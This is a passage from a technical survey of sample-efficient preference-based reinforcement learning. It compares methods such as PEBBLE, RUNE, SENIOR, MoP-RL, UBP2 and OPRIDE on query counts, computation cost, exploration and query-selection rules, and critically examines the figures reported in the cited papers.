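Lee and colleagues tested three simulated locomotion tasks: a cheetah-like runner, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot called Quadruped. A scripted teacher answered the queries, and each result averages ten runs. The baseline, Preference PPO, was their own version of Christiano and colleagues' method, using the newer algorithm PPO. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched the performance of SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 queries.

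This shows that PEBBLE needs fewer queries than the baseline to match its own true-reward learner. We can't tell how many fewer, since the baseline never matched its own. Besides replay, PEBBLE also adds exploration and a different rule for choosing questions. When Lee and colleagues gave Preference PPO the same exploration phase, it improved on Quadruped and the walker, so part of PEBBLE's advantage does not come from replay.

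Their ablation on Quadruped, with 1,400 queries, separates the effects of relabelling and the exploration phase. Relabelling alone significantly improved performance over SAC with stale rewards. Adding the exploration phase further sped up learning and raised the final performance. This is the better evidence for relabelling, although it comes from one task at one query budget.

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also tests relabelling. Its method, SDP, gives the agent a stock of low-quality steps that all start with a reward of zero. On the walker task, performance was worse when those labels stayed at zero for the whole run than when the reward model updated them. The feedback in that test consisted of scores, not comparisons. Relabelling did not prevent SDP from failing on the cheetah task when the stock came from a fully trained agent, because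 giving excellent behaviour zero reward misled the reward model itself.

#### From minutes to days of answering

The robot-arm tasks in Meta-world, a set of simulated manipulation problems, required many more queries, in the thousands or tens of thousands. With that many, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on all six tasks that Lee and colleagues tried. They had randomized the starting and goal positions, which made the tasks harder. The answering times below assume 3 to 5 seconds per answer, the rate of Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

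| Experiment | Queries | Time for a human to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human trials | 50–200 | 2.5–17 minutes |
| Locomotion | 1,400 | 1.2–1.9 hours |
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500–10,000 | 2–14 hours |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000–50,000 | 21–69 hours |

At the top of the range, 50,000 answers take

$$50{,}000 \times 3\ \text{s} \approx 42\ \text{hours} \qquad\text{to}\qquad 50{,}000 \times 5\ \text{s} \approx 69\ \text{hours}$$

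or between five and nine full working days for a single skill. Only a scripted teacher made the experiment feasible. Replay made preference learning cheap enough for a person to teach locomotion in an afternoon. For the hardest manipulation tasks it didn't come close.

The human trials were much smaller. Lee and colleagues taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 queries, Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200, and a one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50. Each trial took at most an hour of human time. They could also choose which leg the robot waved, which showed that the answers were steering the behaviour.

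Christiano and colleagues had used about 900 answers for their backflip, 18 times as many. Nobody ran the two methods side by side on this trick or scored the results on a common scale, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to PEBBLE. The teachers were again the researchers, who knew what a helpful answer looked like.

### What replay costs

Abdelkareem and colleagues call the high cost of relabelling PEBBLE's main limitation. (They describe it as relabelling the preferences, but only the predicted rewards change, and the teacher's answers stay as they were.) The settings for locomotion allow a rough check. With a session every 20,000 steps, a million-step run has at most 50 relabellings, of a buffer that grows by 20,000 steps each time:

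$$20{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 25.5\ \text{million steps}$$

With three reward networks, relabelling takes 76.5 million predictions. The SAC updates in the same run, with batches of 256, process 256 million records, and each record requires running larger networks and computing gradients. Relabelling is therefore a modest part of this run's computation.

However, if the buffer keeps everything, the computation grows with the square of the run's length. A run ten times as long needs about 7.5 billion reward predictions, nearly three times the number of records in its SAC updates. Each prediction would take more computation with camera images. Relabelling after every environment step, to keep up with a continuously changing reward model, would mean scoring steps about 500 billion times even in the million-step run. PEBBLE avoids this by updating the reward model only in sessions,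 and the agent works with a slightly outdated reward between them.

Heavy reuse can also damage the networks that learn from the buffer. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) found that agents tend to overfit their earliest experience and then fail to use later evidence. Periodically resetting part of the agent consistently improved performance on Atari games and simulated control tasks. These agents learned from ordinary rewards, so the result is only indirect evidence about preference learning.

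The analogy still gives some cause for concern. In the example with batches of 256, the step collected at time 10,000 has had about 65% of its uses by step 200,000, when the reward model may still be poor. Relabelling corrects the records in the buffer but doesn't undo what the critic has already learned from the old records. PoLiCER, a later preference-based method, resets its critic, and another, STAR, targets critics that overestimate values.

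Old steps also come from outdated policies. By the end of a million-step run, only 2% of a random batch comes from the latest 20,000 steps. Most updates therefore improve the critic in situations the current policy may no longer enter, such as falls early in training, and few improve it in the situations the policy does enter. It is less clear how much this harms learning in practice, because PEBBLE's ablations compare fresh and stale rewards, not fresh and old behaviour. QPA, a later method, addresses the problem with a hybrid form of replay.

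### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline learning is the limiting case of reuse, and it suits tasks where exploration is dangerous. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive care, where nobody would let an untrained agent experiment with doses, but a clinician could say which course of treatment looks better.

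Offline learning is limited by the coverage of its data. If the records contain no example of a good treatment, the agent can't find one by experimenting. It also can't test its estimates, so if it overestimates how well an unusual action works, the error goes uncorrected. Offline methods are therefore pessimistic, in that they subtract a penalty wherever the data leave their estimates uncertain.

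#### Asking about simulated behaviour

A simple way to ask questions offline is to show the teacher pairs of trajectories from the dataset. Pace and colleagues propose a different method, Sim-OPRL, which makes up new trajectories in a learned model of the environment:

1. Train an ensemble of networks on the dataset to predict what happens after each action. Where their predictions differ, the data are too thin to trust.
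2. Fit an ensemble of reward models to the answers so far.
3. For each reward model, find the policy that would be best if that model were right, with a penalty for entering poorly known territory.
4. Run these policies in the learned model, and show the teacher the two simulated trajectories on whose comparison the reward models disagree most.

After the teacher's last answer, the program trains the final policy with penalties for uncertainty about the rewards and the environment. The questions focus on behaviour that might be best, so the teacher doesn't spend time ranking bad trajectories. Another advantage in medicine is that the teacher never has to see a real patient's record.

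Pace and colleagues counted the queries needed to come within 20 points of the best policy's return, on a scale from 0 to 100. The counts are averages over six experiments.

| Task | Most uncertain pairs from the dataset | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP (a small test problem) | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| MiniGrid-FourRooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 71 | 50 | 36 |
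| Sepsis simulation | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL saved 65% of the queries in the sepsis simulation and 23 to 30% in the three tasks above it. For sepsis, the online method needed only a third as many teacher queries as Sim-OPRL because it could try out its policies in the real environment. Such trials wouldn't be an option in a hospital.

The mathematical guarantee for Sim-OPRL shows how the quality of the data affects the number of queries. Let $\epsilon$ be the acceptable gap to the best policy and $\epsilon_T$ the part of the gap that comes from errors in the learned environment model. For a given level of confidence, the required number of queries is of the order of

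$$N_{\text{queries}} \propto \frac{1}{(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2}$$

With a target of 20 points, a dataset that leaves $\epsilon_T = 15$ needs four times as many queries as one that leaves $\epsilon_T = 10$. Once $\epsilon_T$ reaches 20, the guarantee does not hold, however many queries are made. In experiments on the Star MDP, smaller or worse datasets also required more queries. The exception was a dataset of purely optimal behaviour, which made the reward hard to learn because it gave the teacher too little variety to compare.

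#### What ten answers can do

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, reduced the number of queries further. Their method takes both clips from the dataset but chooses them by estimated value instead of by reward. It trains two value functions, $V_1$ and $V_2$, on two different reward models and looks for the pair of trajectories $\tau_1, \tau_2$ with the largest

$$\big|\big(V_1(\tau_1)-V_2(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_1(\tau_2)-V_2(\tau_2)\big)\big|$$

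Suppose $V_1$ gives the two trajectories 8 and 4, while $V_2$ gives them 3 and 6. The expression equals 7, and because the value functions rank the pair in opposite orders, the teacher's answer counts against one of them. If $V_1$ instead gave 8 and 9 and $V_2$ gave 3 and 4, their values would differ by 5 on each trajectory, but both would rank the second trajectory higher by 1. The expression would be zero, and the question would waste the teacher's time.

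OPRIDE also uses pessimistic estimates for uncertain values. It lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of records in a batch whose value estimates vary most, so an inflated estimate of the next state's value counts for less.

With ten queries per task, OPRIDE averaged about 67 points on ten Meta-world tasks, calculated from the individual scores that Yang and colleagues list, although they print the average as 65.3. The best competing method averaged 57. Choosing queries by value made a large difference on some tasks. When a robot arm had to insert a peg, the score was 79 if the program chose queries by value and about 10 if it chose them by differences in reward.

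On Drawer Open, OPRIDE reached a normalized score of 69 with ten queries, while PEBBLE was given 25,000 to 50,000. The two results use different measures of performance, and comparing query counts leaves out what OPRIDE's dataset contributes. Each Meta-world dataset holds 1,000 trajectories, of which 50 come from a scripted expert with some noise added and the rest from a version of that expert that acts at random 80% of the time. OPRIDE's agent can therefore find nearly competent behaviour in its dataset, whereas PEBBLE's agent has to discover it through its own exploration.

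Some of the score doesn't come from the answers either. Yang and colleagues trained the same offline learner with every reward set to zero. On the task of pushing an object, it scored 57.5, against 59.1 for OPRIDE with ten answers. On a soccer task, even training on the true reward with its sign reversed scored 44.0, against 45.4 for OPRIDE. A pessimistic learner stays close to its data whatever the rewards are, so it can score well when the data contain good behaviour. The answers clearly mattered on other tasks. Scores rose from 29.0 with zero rewards to 78.5 with OPRIDE on sweeping, and from 7.6 to 59.4 on pushing a coffee cup.

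The figures for the pushing task also look inconsistent. Another table in the paper gives a score of 1.2 for a method labelled behaviour cloning (plain imitation of the data). An offline learner of this type should do little more than imitate when every reward is zero, so the gap between 1.2 and 57.5 is hard to explain.

Yang and colleagues also tested OPRIDE with human teachers on five Atari games. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game. OPRIDE outscored four other offline methods on every game, reaching 257 points in Breakout, compared with 154 for the next best method.

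Answering more queries helps up to a point. On a task with a hammer, going from 10 to 30 queries raised OPRIDE's score from 50 to 79, and the next 70 queries added less than one point. On a disassembly task, 100 queries brought the score to only 38. The shortfall probably comes from the data or the offline learner. If it comes from the data, the agent needs new experience.

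## Exploration and planning that save environment steps

An online agent can collect experience that a fixed dataset lacks, but only if it reaches the relevant states. Poor exploration wastes both environment steps and queries. If a robot arm has to open a drawer but never touches the handle in its first 100,000 steps, no answer about those steps can train the reward model to favor pulling it. Similarly, the Pong agents learned little about winning points from early answers.

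PEBBLE's exploration phase ends before the first query, so the teacher's answers cannot guide it. Later methods continue exploring after they receive answers and use those answers to guide exploration.

### A bonus for uncertain rewards

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add an exploration bonus to the predicted reward. Their method, RUNE, trains the policy on

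$$r^{\text{total}}_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

where $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of three reward networks' predictions. The networks learn from the same answers but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree on behaviour that resembles the teacher's clips and to spread out elsewhere. The bonus draws the agent towards behaviour that the answers don't yet cover, which then becomes available for new questions.

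The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05, so with rewards between −1 and 1, the bonus changes which of two actions ranks higher only when their mean rewards are close. Suppose the networks score one action at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and all three score another at 0.41. The first action has the lower mean, 0.40, but its standard deviation is 0.36, so the bonus raises its total to 0.418 and it ranks higher. Once the weight has halved, that total drops to 0.409, just below the second action's 0.41. Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates $\rho$, which halve the weight in about 700, 7,000 or 69,000 steps. Even at the slowest rate, less than 1% of the initial weight is left halfway through a million-step run.

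RUNE needs almost no extra computation, because PEBBLE already has the three reward networks. When RUNE relabels the replay buffer, it recalculates each step's standard deviation along with its reward, so the bonus shrinks for behaviour where new answers have made the networks' predictions more similar.

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE with a scripted teacher on six Meta-world tasks. On all six, PEBBLE with RUNE did at least as well as plain PEBBLE while using half as many queries. On Window Close, for example, PEBBLE with RUNE reached 99% success with 500 queries, while plain PEBBLE reached 94% with 1,000. RUNE also raised the on-policy method's success rate on a button-pressing task from 35% to 51% with 10,000 queries.

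Each of these figures is an average of only five runs. On Sweep Into with 10,000 queries, plain PEBBLE averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. RUNE's 100% there amounts to one more successful run. Liang and colleagues also reported the best of several settings for RUNE but ran plain PEBBLE with its original settings. Their comparison with other exploration bonuses is fairer because they tuned those similarly. Bonuses for unfamiliar situations also sped up PEBBLE, but RUNE learned faster on every task.

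A bonus for disagreement disappears when three networks that learned from the same answers are all wrong in the same way, so it can't correct them. The networks can also disagree about things that have nothing to do with the task.

### Exploring where the teacher's preferences point

The second problem appeared when Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, mapped where a robot arm went while learning to lock a door. With RUNE, the arm showed no obvious exploration around the lock in the first 200,000 steps. Their own method, SENIOR, uses the teacher's past comparisons to decide where to explore, and also changes which clips the teacher sees.

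It starts by ruling out clips in which little happens. For a pair of segments, the program estimates how densely the gripper's positions $p_t$ cluster within each clip, and computes a motion score:

$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_t \hat f_{\sigma^1}(p_t) + \sum_t \hat f_{\sigma^2}(p_t)}$$

The density $\hat f$ is highest at every step when the gripper hovers in one spot for all 50 steps of a clip. It is up to 50 times lower, and the score correspondingly higher, when the gripper never comes near the same place twice. The program keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. For each remaining clip, it uses principal component analysis to find the main direction of motion, $v$. It then shows the teacher the pairs with the lowest $v^1 \cdot v^2$, because an arm moving left and an arm moving up are easier to compare than two nearly identical reaches.

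(The formula has a loose end. Principal component analysis returns an axis whose sign is arbitrary, so two clips of the same leftward motion could score −1 and look like opposites, unless the program fixes the signs.)

For exploration, SENIOR compares two densities at each gripper position:

$$g(p) = \frac{\hat f_{\mathcal P}(p)}{\hat f_{\mathcal E}(p)}$$

Here $\hat f_{\mathcal P}$ comes from the preference data and $\hat f_{\mathcal E}$ from the agent's own visits. If the area around the lock accounts for 10% of the positions in the preference data but 1% of the visits, $g$ is about 10. For a corner with 10% of the positions and 20% of the visits, $g$ is 0.5. The program rescales $g$ to between 0 and 1 and adds it to the predicted reward with a decaying weight, as in RUNE. The bonus depends only on where the gripper is, so it is the same whether the door is locked or unlocked, and the reward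 model has to distinguish the two.

Ni and colleagues added SENIOR to PEBBLE and to Meta-Reward-Net, which also adjusts its reward model based on how well the critic predicts the teacher's answers. The table shows average success on six Meta-world tasks, four with a budget of 250 queries and two with 1,000.

| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
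| PEBBLE with RUNE | 56% | 60% |
| PEBBLE with SENIOR | 76% | 86% |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 50% | 54% |
| Meta-Reward-Net with RUNE | 59% | 70% |
| Meta-Reward-Net with SENIOR | 88% | 97% |

With SENIOR, both systems did better after half a million steps than any of the others did after a million. On Window Open, however, PEBBLE with SENIOR ended at 68%, below the 78% of Meta-Reward-Net with RUNE. RUNE's gain over plain PEBBLE was a modest 7 points in these tests, which were run by a different group from the one that invented it.

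Ni and colleagues also claim at least a fourfold saving in queries. On Door Lock, the Meta-Reward-Net version came close to 100% with 250 queries, while other methods needed 1,000 or more. They varied the query budget on only two tasks, so the factor of four may not hold on other tasks. Removing either half of SENIOR slowed learning, with the choice of clips mattering more on Door Lock and the exploration bonus on Handle Press.

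Clips that show distinct motions are meant to be easier for people to compare. The teacher in these experiments was a program that adds up true rewards, so the difficulty of a comparison did not affect its answers. The measured benefit of choosing clips this way must therefore come from what the reward model learned from them. In a separate test, 10% wrong answers reduced performance dramatically, so easier comparisons could help even more with a human teacher, if people do make fewer mistakes on them.

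The policies also worked on a physical arm. In 20 trials per task on two door and two box tasks, the Meta-Reward-Net version of SENIOR succeeded 60 to 100% of the time, compared with 10 to 50% for PEBBLE. Ni and colleagues did all the training in simulation and used each method's best run, so the trials are better evidence of transfer to hardware than of environment steps saved on hardware.

### Trying actions in a learned model

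RUNE and SENIOR still need a real environment step for each attempt. With a dynamics model like Sim-OPRL's, a network that predicts the result of each action, the agent can simulate most of its attempts instead. Training this model requires no teacher, and each environment step provides plenty to learn from. For a simulated one-legged hopper, a step gives the network 11 numbers to predict, whereas comparing two whole clips yields at most about one bit.

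Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, combined a dynamics model with preference learning in a method called MoP-RL. It chooses each action by the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw many random sequences of actions.
2. Predict where each sequence leads, and add up the predicted rewards along the way. MoP-RL includes a bonus for unfamiliar situations.
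3. Keep the best sequences, and draw new ones that resemble them.
4. Repeat several times, then execute only the first action of the resulting plan and start again from the new situation.

MoP-RL also saves some of the discarded plans from every round and builds its queries from them, so the teacher compares imagined behaviour and the queries require no environment steps. The plans range from poor ones in early rounds to those the reward model currently rates highest in late rounds, which gives the teacher variety and a chance to catch mistakes before the robot acts on them.

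Before the first query to the teacher, MoP-RL needs a dynamics model trained on data from exploring the real environment. Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 to 5,000 episodes, depending on the task. They could also start the reward model from a few imperfect demonstrations. A network imitates the demonstrations inside the learned dynamics model, with varying amounts of random action mixed in. The program then ranks the attempts without a teacher, on the assumption that less random attempts are better.

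Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, giving both methods the same number of scripted answers. For the mazes, the table shows the results of MoP-RL without demonstrations.

| Task | Method | Episodes of exploration | Episodes of reward learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple maze | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| Simple maze | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze seen through a camera | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
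| Maze seen through a camera | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Scratching an itch | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Reward of −46.1 |
| Scratching an itch | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Reward of −26.9 |

MoP-RL needs significantly fewer interactions in the reward-learning phase, as Liu and colleagues conclude, but in the simple maze it used 1,030 episodes in total, compared with 350 for PEBBLE. On the camera version, MoP-RL was ahead whether counting only the reward-learning phase or all episodes, and ten demonstrations raised its success to 69%. PEBBLE wasn't designed for images, though, and Liu and colleagues had to adapt it.

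The dynamics model can save environment steps overall if several people want different things from the same robot, because the physics doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. In the simple maze, MoP-RL would need about 30 episodes for each further user. Its total would fall below PEBBLE's with the fourth user if PEBBLE starts from scratch for each one, or with the sixth if PEBBLE reuses its exploration phase.

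Imagined queries also take computing time, and the teacher has to be available throughout. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, raise both objections to MoP-RL. In their method, DROPJ, the user explores by driving a car for a few minutes inside a model learned from recorded drives, then compares clips of their own driving. In experiments with real users, this took significantly less computing than other ways of generating the clips, though it still requires the recorded drives.

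### Planning towards uncertainty

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, do without data collected in advance. Their agent learns its dynamics model while it learns the task, and it plans its way towards whatever it is unsure about. UBP2 has an ensemble of networks for the reward, another for the dynamics, and a third for the value, meaning the return to expect beyond the end of the plan. It scores a plan of $H$ actions by the expected value of

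$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big)$$

Each $\mu$ is an ensemble's average prediction and each $\sigma$ is its uncertainty, with $r$ for reward, $d$ for dynamics and $q$ for value. RUNE can only add its bonus to steps the agent has already taken, and the critic then has to learn from them. UBP2 calculates the bonus for imagined steps, so the agent can go directly to a situation it has never visited.

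The program adjusts the weights $\lambda$ automatically. It lowers a weight when the current policy already leads to more uncertainty than a slowly changing copy of that policy does, and raises it otherwise.

Training on the Meta-world tasks runs as follows:

1. The planner draws 512 action sequences, each 7 or 11 steps long, keeps the 64 best and refines them over six rounds.
2. The agent executes the first action, stores the step and updates the ensembles. It also trains an ordinary policy network, which doesn't yet control the robot during training.
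3. About every 2,500 steps, the teacher answers 12 to 50 queries about behaviour that the agent has actually carried out.
4. When the query budget runs out, the planner stops and the policy network takes over for the rest of the run.

At these settings the planner controls the robot for roughly the first 100,000 to 520,000 steps, depending on the task.

Query selection in step 3 is also optimistic. For each candidate pair, every reward network predicts the probability that the first segment is better. The pair's score is the mean of those probabilities plus their standard deviation, and the highest-scoring pairs among all the sampled candidates are selected. Nabail and colleagues describe this as favouring segments with high reward and high uncertainty, but the formula can favour pairs on which the networks already agree. If all the networks predict 0.99, the pair scores 0.99. If three networks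 predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the pair scores only 0.74, although a label for it would give the reward model far more information.

The theoretical analysis in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that optimistic methods for language models tend to gather comparisons that miss the most informative uncertainties about reward differences. In the worst case, such a method keeps losing reward at a constant rate for an exponentially long time. UBP2 uses a different rule that worked well in practice, and removing it lowered average performance by 6.8 points.

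### How much the planner gained

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-world tasks for a million steps each, with 5 to 15 runs per task and 500 to 10,000 scripted answers. They averaged the success rate over all of training, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs. A method that jumps from 0 to 100% success after 250,000 steps would score 75, so the score depends on how early a method learns as well as how good its final policy is.

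| Task | UBP2 | UBP2 without optimism | Meta-Reward-Net | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 93.1 | 74.7 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Coffee Button | 86.2 | 75.3 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| Drawer Open | 77.7 | 43.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Sweep Into | 36.4 | 1.1 | 28.3 | 35.5 |
| Hammer | 29.9 | 14.8 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 76.1 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 60.8 |

The version without optimism has the same dynamics model and planner, but no uncertainty terms and no optimistic choice of queries. It scored only one or two points more than the methods that learn no dynamics model. On these tasks, then, planning with a learned model helped little until the agent also used it to explore where it was uncertain. About half of the gain from optimism came from Drawer Open and Sweep Into.

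The ablations also bear on RUNE's use of reward uncertainty. Removing reward uncertainty from the planning score lowered the average score by only 0.6 points, and on Door Open the score rose from 70.7 to 84.5. Removing value uncertainty lowered the average by 1.8 points, and removing dynamics uncertainty lowered it by 6.3. Removing reward uncertainty likely had little effect because the value networks learn from the reward networks' predictions, so value uncertainty already reflects some of the reward uncertainty. With five runs per variant, the small differences could also be noise.

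On Hammer, the best of the four methods scored only 29.9 despite a budget of 10,000 answers, which would take a person 8 to 14 hours to give. In two smaller tests that used camera images, UBP2 beat the methods without a dynamics model on a walker but lost to them on a cheetah-like runner.

Nabail and colleagues chose the planning horizon separately for each task. Looking 11 steps ahead instead of 7 cut the score on Sweep Into from 36.4 to 15.0, but the longer horizon was better on other tasks. Anyone with a new task would have to try both. If that takes two full runs on a physical robot, the second run's million steps could be more than the planner saves.

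This comparison did not include SENIOR. SENIOR's own tests used fewer queries on the four tasks the two studies share and reported success at fixed points in training, so the results don't show which of the two methods is more efficient.

UBP2 also replaces environment steps with computation. For every real step, it runs six rounds of 512 sequences, each 7 steps long, for a total of 21,504 imagined steps. On Hammer, the planner is active for about 500,000 real steps, which adds up to nearly 11 billion imagined ones, before counting each ensemble member separately. The sequences in a round can run in parallel, but six rounds of 7 steps still require 42 consecutive predictions. A robot that acts ten times a second would have about 2.4 milliseconds for each. The extra computation is probably worthwhile on a robot, where time is expensive, if the hardware can keep up, but it may not be in a fast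 simulator.

Seeking out uncertainty is also riskier on a real machine, because the planner steers towards situations that its models predict badly. Nabail and colleagues reversed the bonus after training, so that the planner avoided uncertainty. Success fell on all four tasks they list, from 77.7 to 30.8 on Drawer Open. They suspect that the uncertainty estimates are useful for exploring but a poor measure of danger.

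## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A run of a million environment steps can be divided into 20,000 clips of 50 steps, which make about 200 million possible pairs. On the locomotion tasks, PEBBLE's teacher compared at most 1,400 pairs. Exploration affects which clips exist, but the algorithm still has to choose which pairs to show the teacher.

### What an answer is worth

An answer is useful if it leads to a better policy. The ideal query is therefore the one with the highest expected value of information, meaning the improvement in the agent that the program can expect from learning the answer. For a query $q$ with possible answers $y$, it is

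$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_y P(y\,|\,q)\;\mathbb E\big[J(\pi_{q,y})\,\big|\,q,y\big] \;-\; \mathbb E\big[J(\pi)\big]$$

where $J$ is the true expected return, $\pi$ is the policy that training would produce from the answers so far, and $\pi_{q,y}$ is the policy it would produce with the new answer added. Nobody knows the true reward, so the expectations average over all the reward functions that are still plausible.

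Suppose a robot could learn either to shuffle or to stride, and two reward functions are equally plausible. One gives shuffling 10 points and striding 6, and the other gives them 4 and 8. Without a query, the robot can expect 7 points from either gait. If a query reveals which function is right, the robot can pick the better gait and earn 10 or 8 points, an average of 9, so the query is worth 2 points. Now suppose instead that the two functions differ only in whether they penalize falling forwards or falling backwards more. If neither gait ever falls, finding out which function is right is worth nothing, however large the difference between them.

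In a real task, the program would have to train a new policy for every possible answer to every candidate query. With 100 candidates, two answers each and only 20,000 environment steps per policy, choosing the queries for one session would take 4 million steps. Lee and colleagues call the calculation intractable because it requires averaging over every trajectory the updated policy might produce. Like most of the field, they settle for queries likely to change the reward model.

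### Three cheaper rules

PEBBLE's code can choose queries in three ways:

- Uniform sampling picks pairs of clips at random.
- Disagreement sampling draws a large batch of random pairs and keeps those on which the reward networks' predicted probabilities $\hat P_i[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]$ have the highest variance. The original method of 2017 used this rule.
- Entropy sampling keeps the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50:50, where the entropy $H(\hat P)$ is highest. Lee and colleagues used it by default.

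(Ni and colleagues describe entropy-based selection as picking clips whose observations lie far from their neighbours. That resembles PEBBLE's exploration bonus more than its rule for choosing queries.)

Entropy and disagreement can give very different results. Suppose three reward networks predict the following probabilities that the teacher prefers the first clip of a pair:

| Pair | Predictions | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Variance |
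|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.107 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |

Entropy sampling ranks the pairs equally, while disagreement sampling picks pair A. If the three networks are equally likely to be right beforehand and the teacher prefers the first clip of pair A, their probabilities of being right become 60%, 33% and 7%. Either answer to pair B leaves all three at 33%. On average, the answer to pair A provides 0.35 bits of information about which network is right, compared with none for pair B.

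Pair B may show two equally good strides. The teacher then chooses at random, so entropy sampling has selected a pair whose answer teaches the reward model nothing useful. Retraining on that answer does some harm, because it pushes apart the rewards of two clips that should be rewarded equally. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a failure to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true rewards, and more answers can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the teacher's response, which remains however much the model learns. Entropy includes both, so entropy sampling also tends to select pairs that are hard for a person to judge. A scripted teacher answers those as quickly as any others, which may be why entropy and disagreement have performed about equally well in simulation.

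Their own method, DUO, first discards every pair on which all the networks favour the same clip. It then ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the networks' highest and lowest predictions, which is 0.8 for pair A and 0 for pair B. Feng and colleagues prefer this gap to the variance because estimating the variance accurately may require many networks, and ensembles in this field are small.

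Selecting queries by disagreement has the same weaknesses as RUNE's exploration bonus. It misses a useful question if all the networks predict 0.5 for pair B because none has learned which option is preferred, and it can favour an irrelevant one, like the direction of the robot's fall in the earlier example. Yang and colleagues similarly criticise it in the offline setting as inefficient at finding the best policy. Their own rule, which compares value functions, is closer to the ideal. So is a 2021 method by Lindner and colleagues, which picks the queries that should reveal most about the best policy, though Feng and colleagues consider it computationally demanding.

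The experimental results are mixed. Ni and colleagues say that both kinds of uncertainty sampling outperform random selection on complex tasks. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such rules often beat random selection only marginally, citing experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Ibarz and colleagues. In the original 2017 experiments, disagreement sampling even worsened performance on some tasks. These results are disappointing for a rule that needs several reward networks and a large pool of candidates.

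### Queries about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Hu and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to what they call query-policy misalignment. PEBBLE draws its candidate pairs from the whole replay buffer, which also holds behavior from earlier, less capable policies. Comparing two examples of that older behavior may improve the reward model considerably, but the improvement does little for the current policy's training if that policy no longer behaves that way.

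Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small navigation task. An agent starts at the point (1, 1) and has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible, moving by up to 1 in each direction per step, so a perfect route takes nine steps. The teacher answers only eight queries, one per session, about clips of five steps. They ran PEBBLE with uniform sampling, with disagreement sampling, and with a rule that picks recently collected clips. Uniform and disagreement sampling typically selected clips from outside the region the current policy was visiting. The agent learned much faster with recent clips.

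In this task, the true reward was the negative distance to the goal. The reward learned from recent clips discouraged detours more strictly than the true reward, so it guided the agent better at that stage. A reward model can evidently be useful for training without being accurate everywhere.

Hu and colleagues checked for misalignment on larger tasks by measuring how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the clips PEBBLE selected. The likelihood was low on two walker tasks and a cheetah task. Restricting queries to recent behaviour, with no other change to PEBBLE, raised both the likelihood and the agent's performance.

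They also give a simple error bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the reward model over the situations and actions that the current policy $\pi$ visits, and let $\alpha$ be the critic's average error in learning the values that the predicted rewards imply. The total error in the estimated values, averaged over the same visits, is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to an error of 1 in the estimated return. Errors in places the policy doesn't visit have no effect on the bound. (Strictly, the proof requires the policy's situations one step later to follow the same distribution as its situations now. That is roughly true of a steady gait, but less so of a nine-step walk to a goal.)

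However, misalignment can't be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues note that on-policy methods avoid it because their queries are naturally drawn from the current policy's behaviour. Yet the 2017 method was on-policy, and disagreement sampling still hurt it on some tasks. Ties, shared errors or irrelevant disagreements must have contributed there.

### Asking about the last ten episodes

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, QPA (query-policy alignment), is simple enough that adding it to an existing program takes about 20 lines of code. It changes which clips the teacher sees and which steps the critic learns from:

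1. The program keeps a short list of the most recent trajectories. On most tasks it holds 10, on two of the robot-arm tasks 30, and on Door Open 60.
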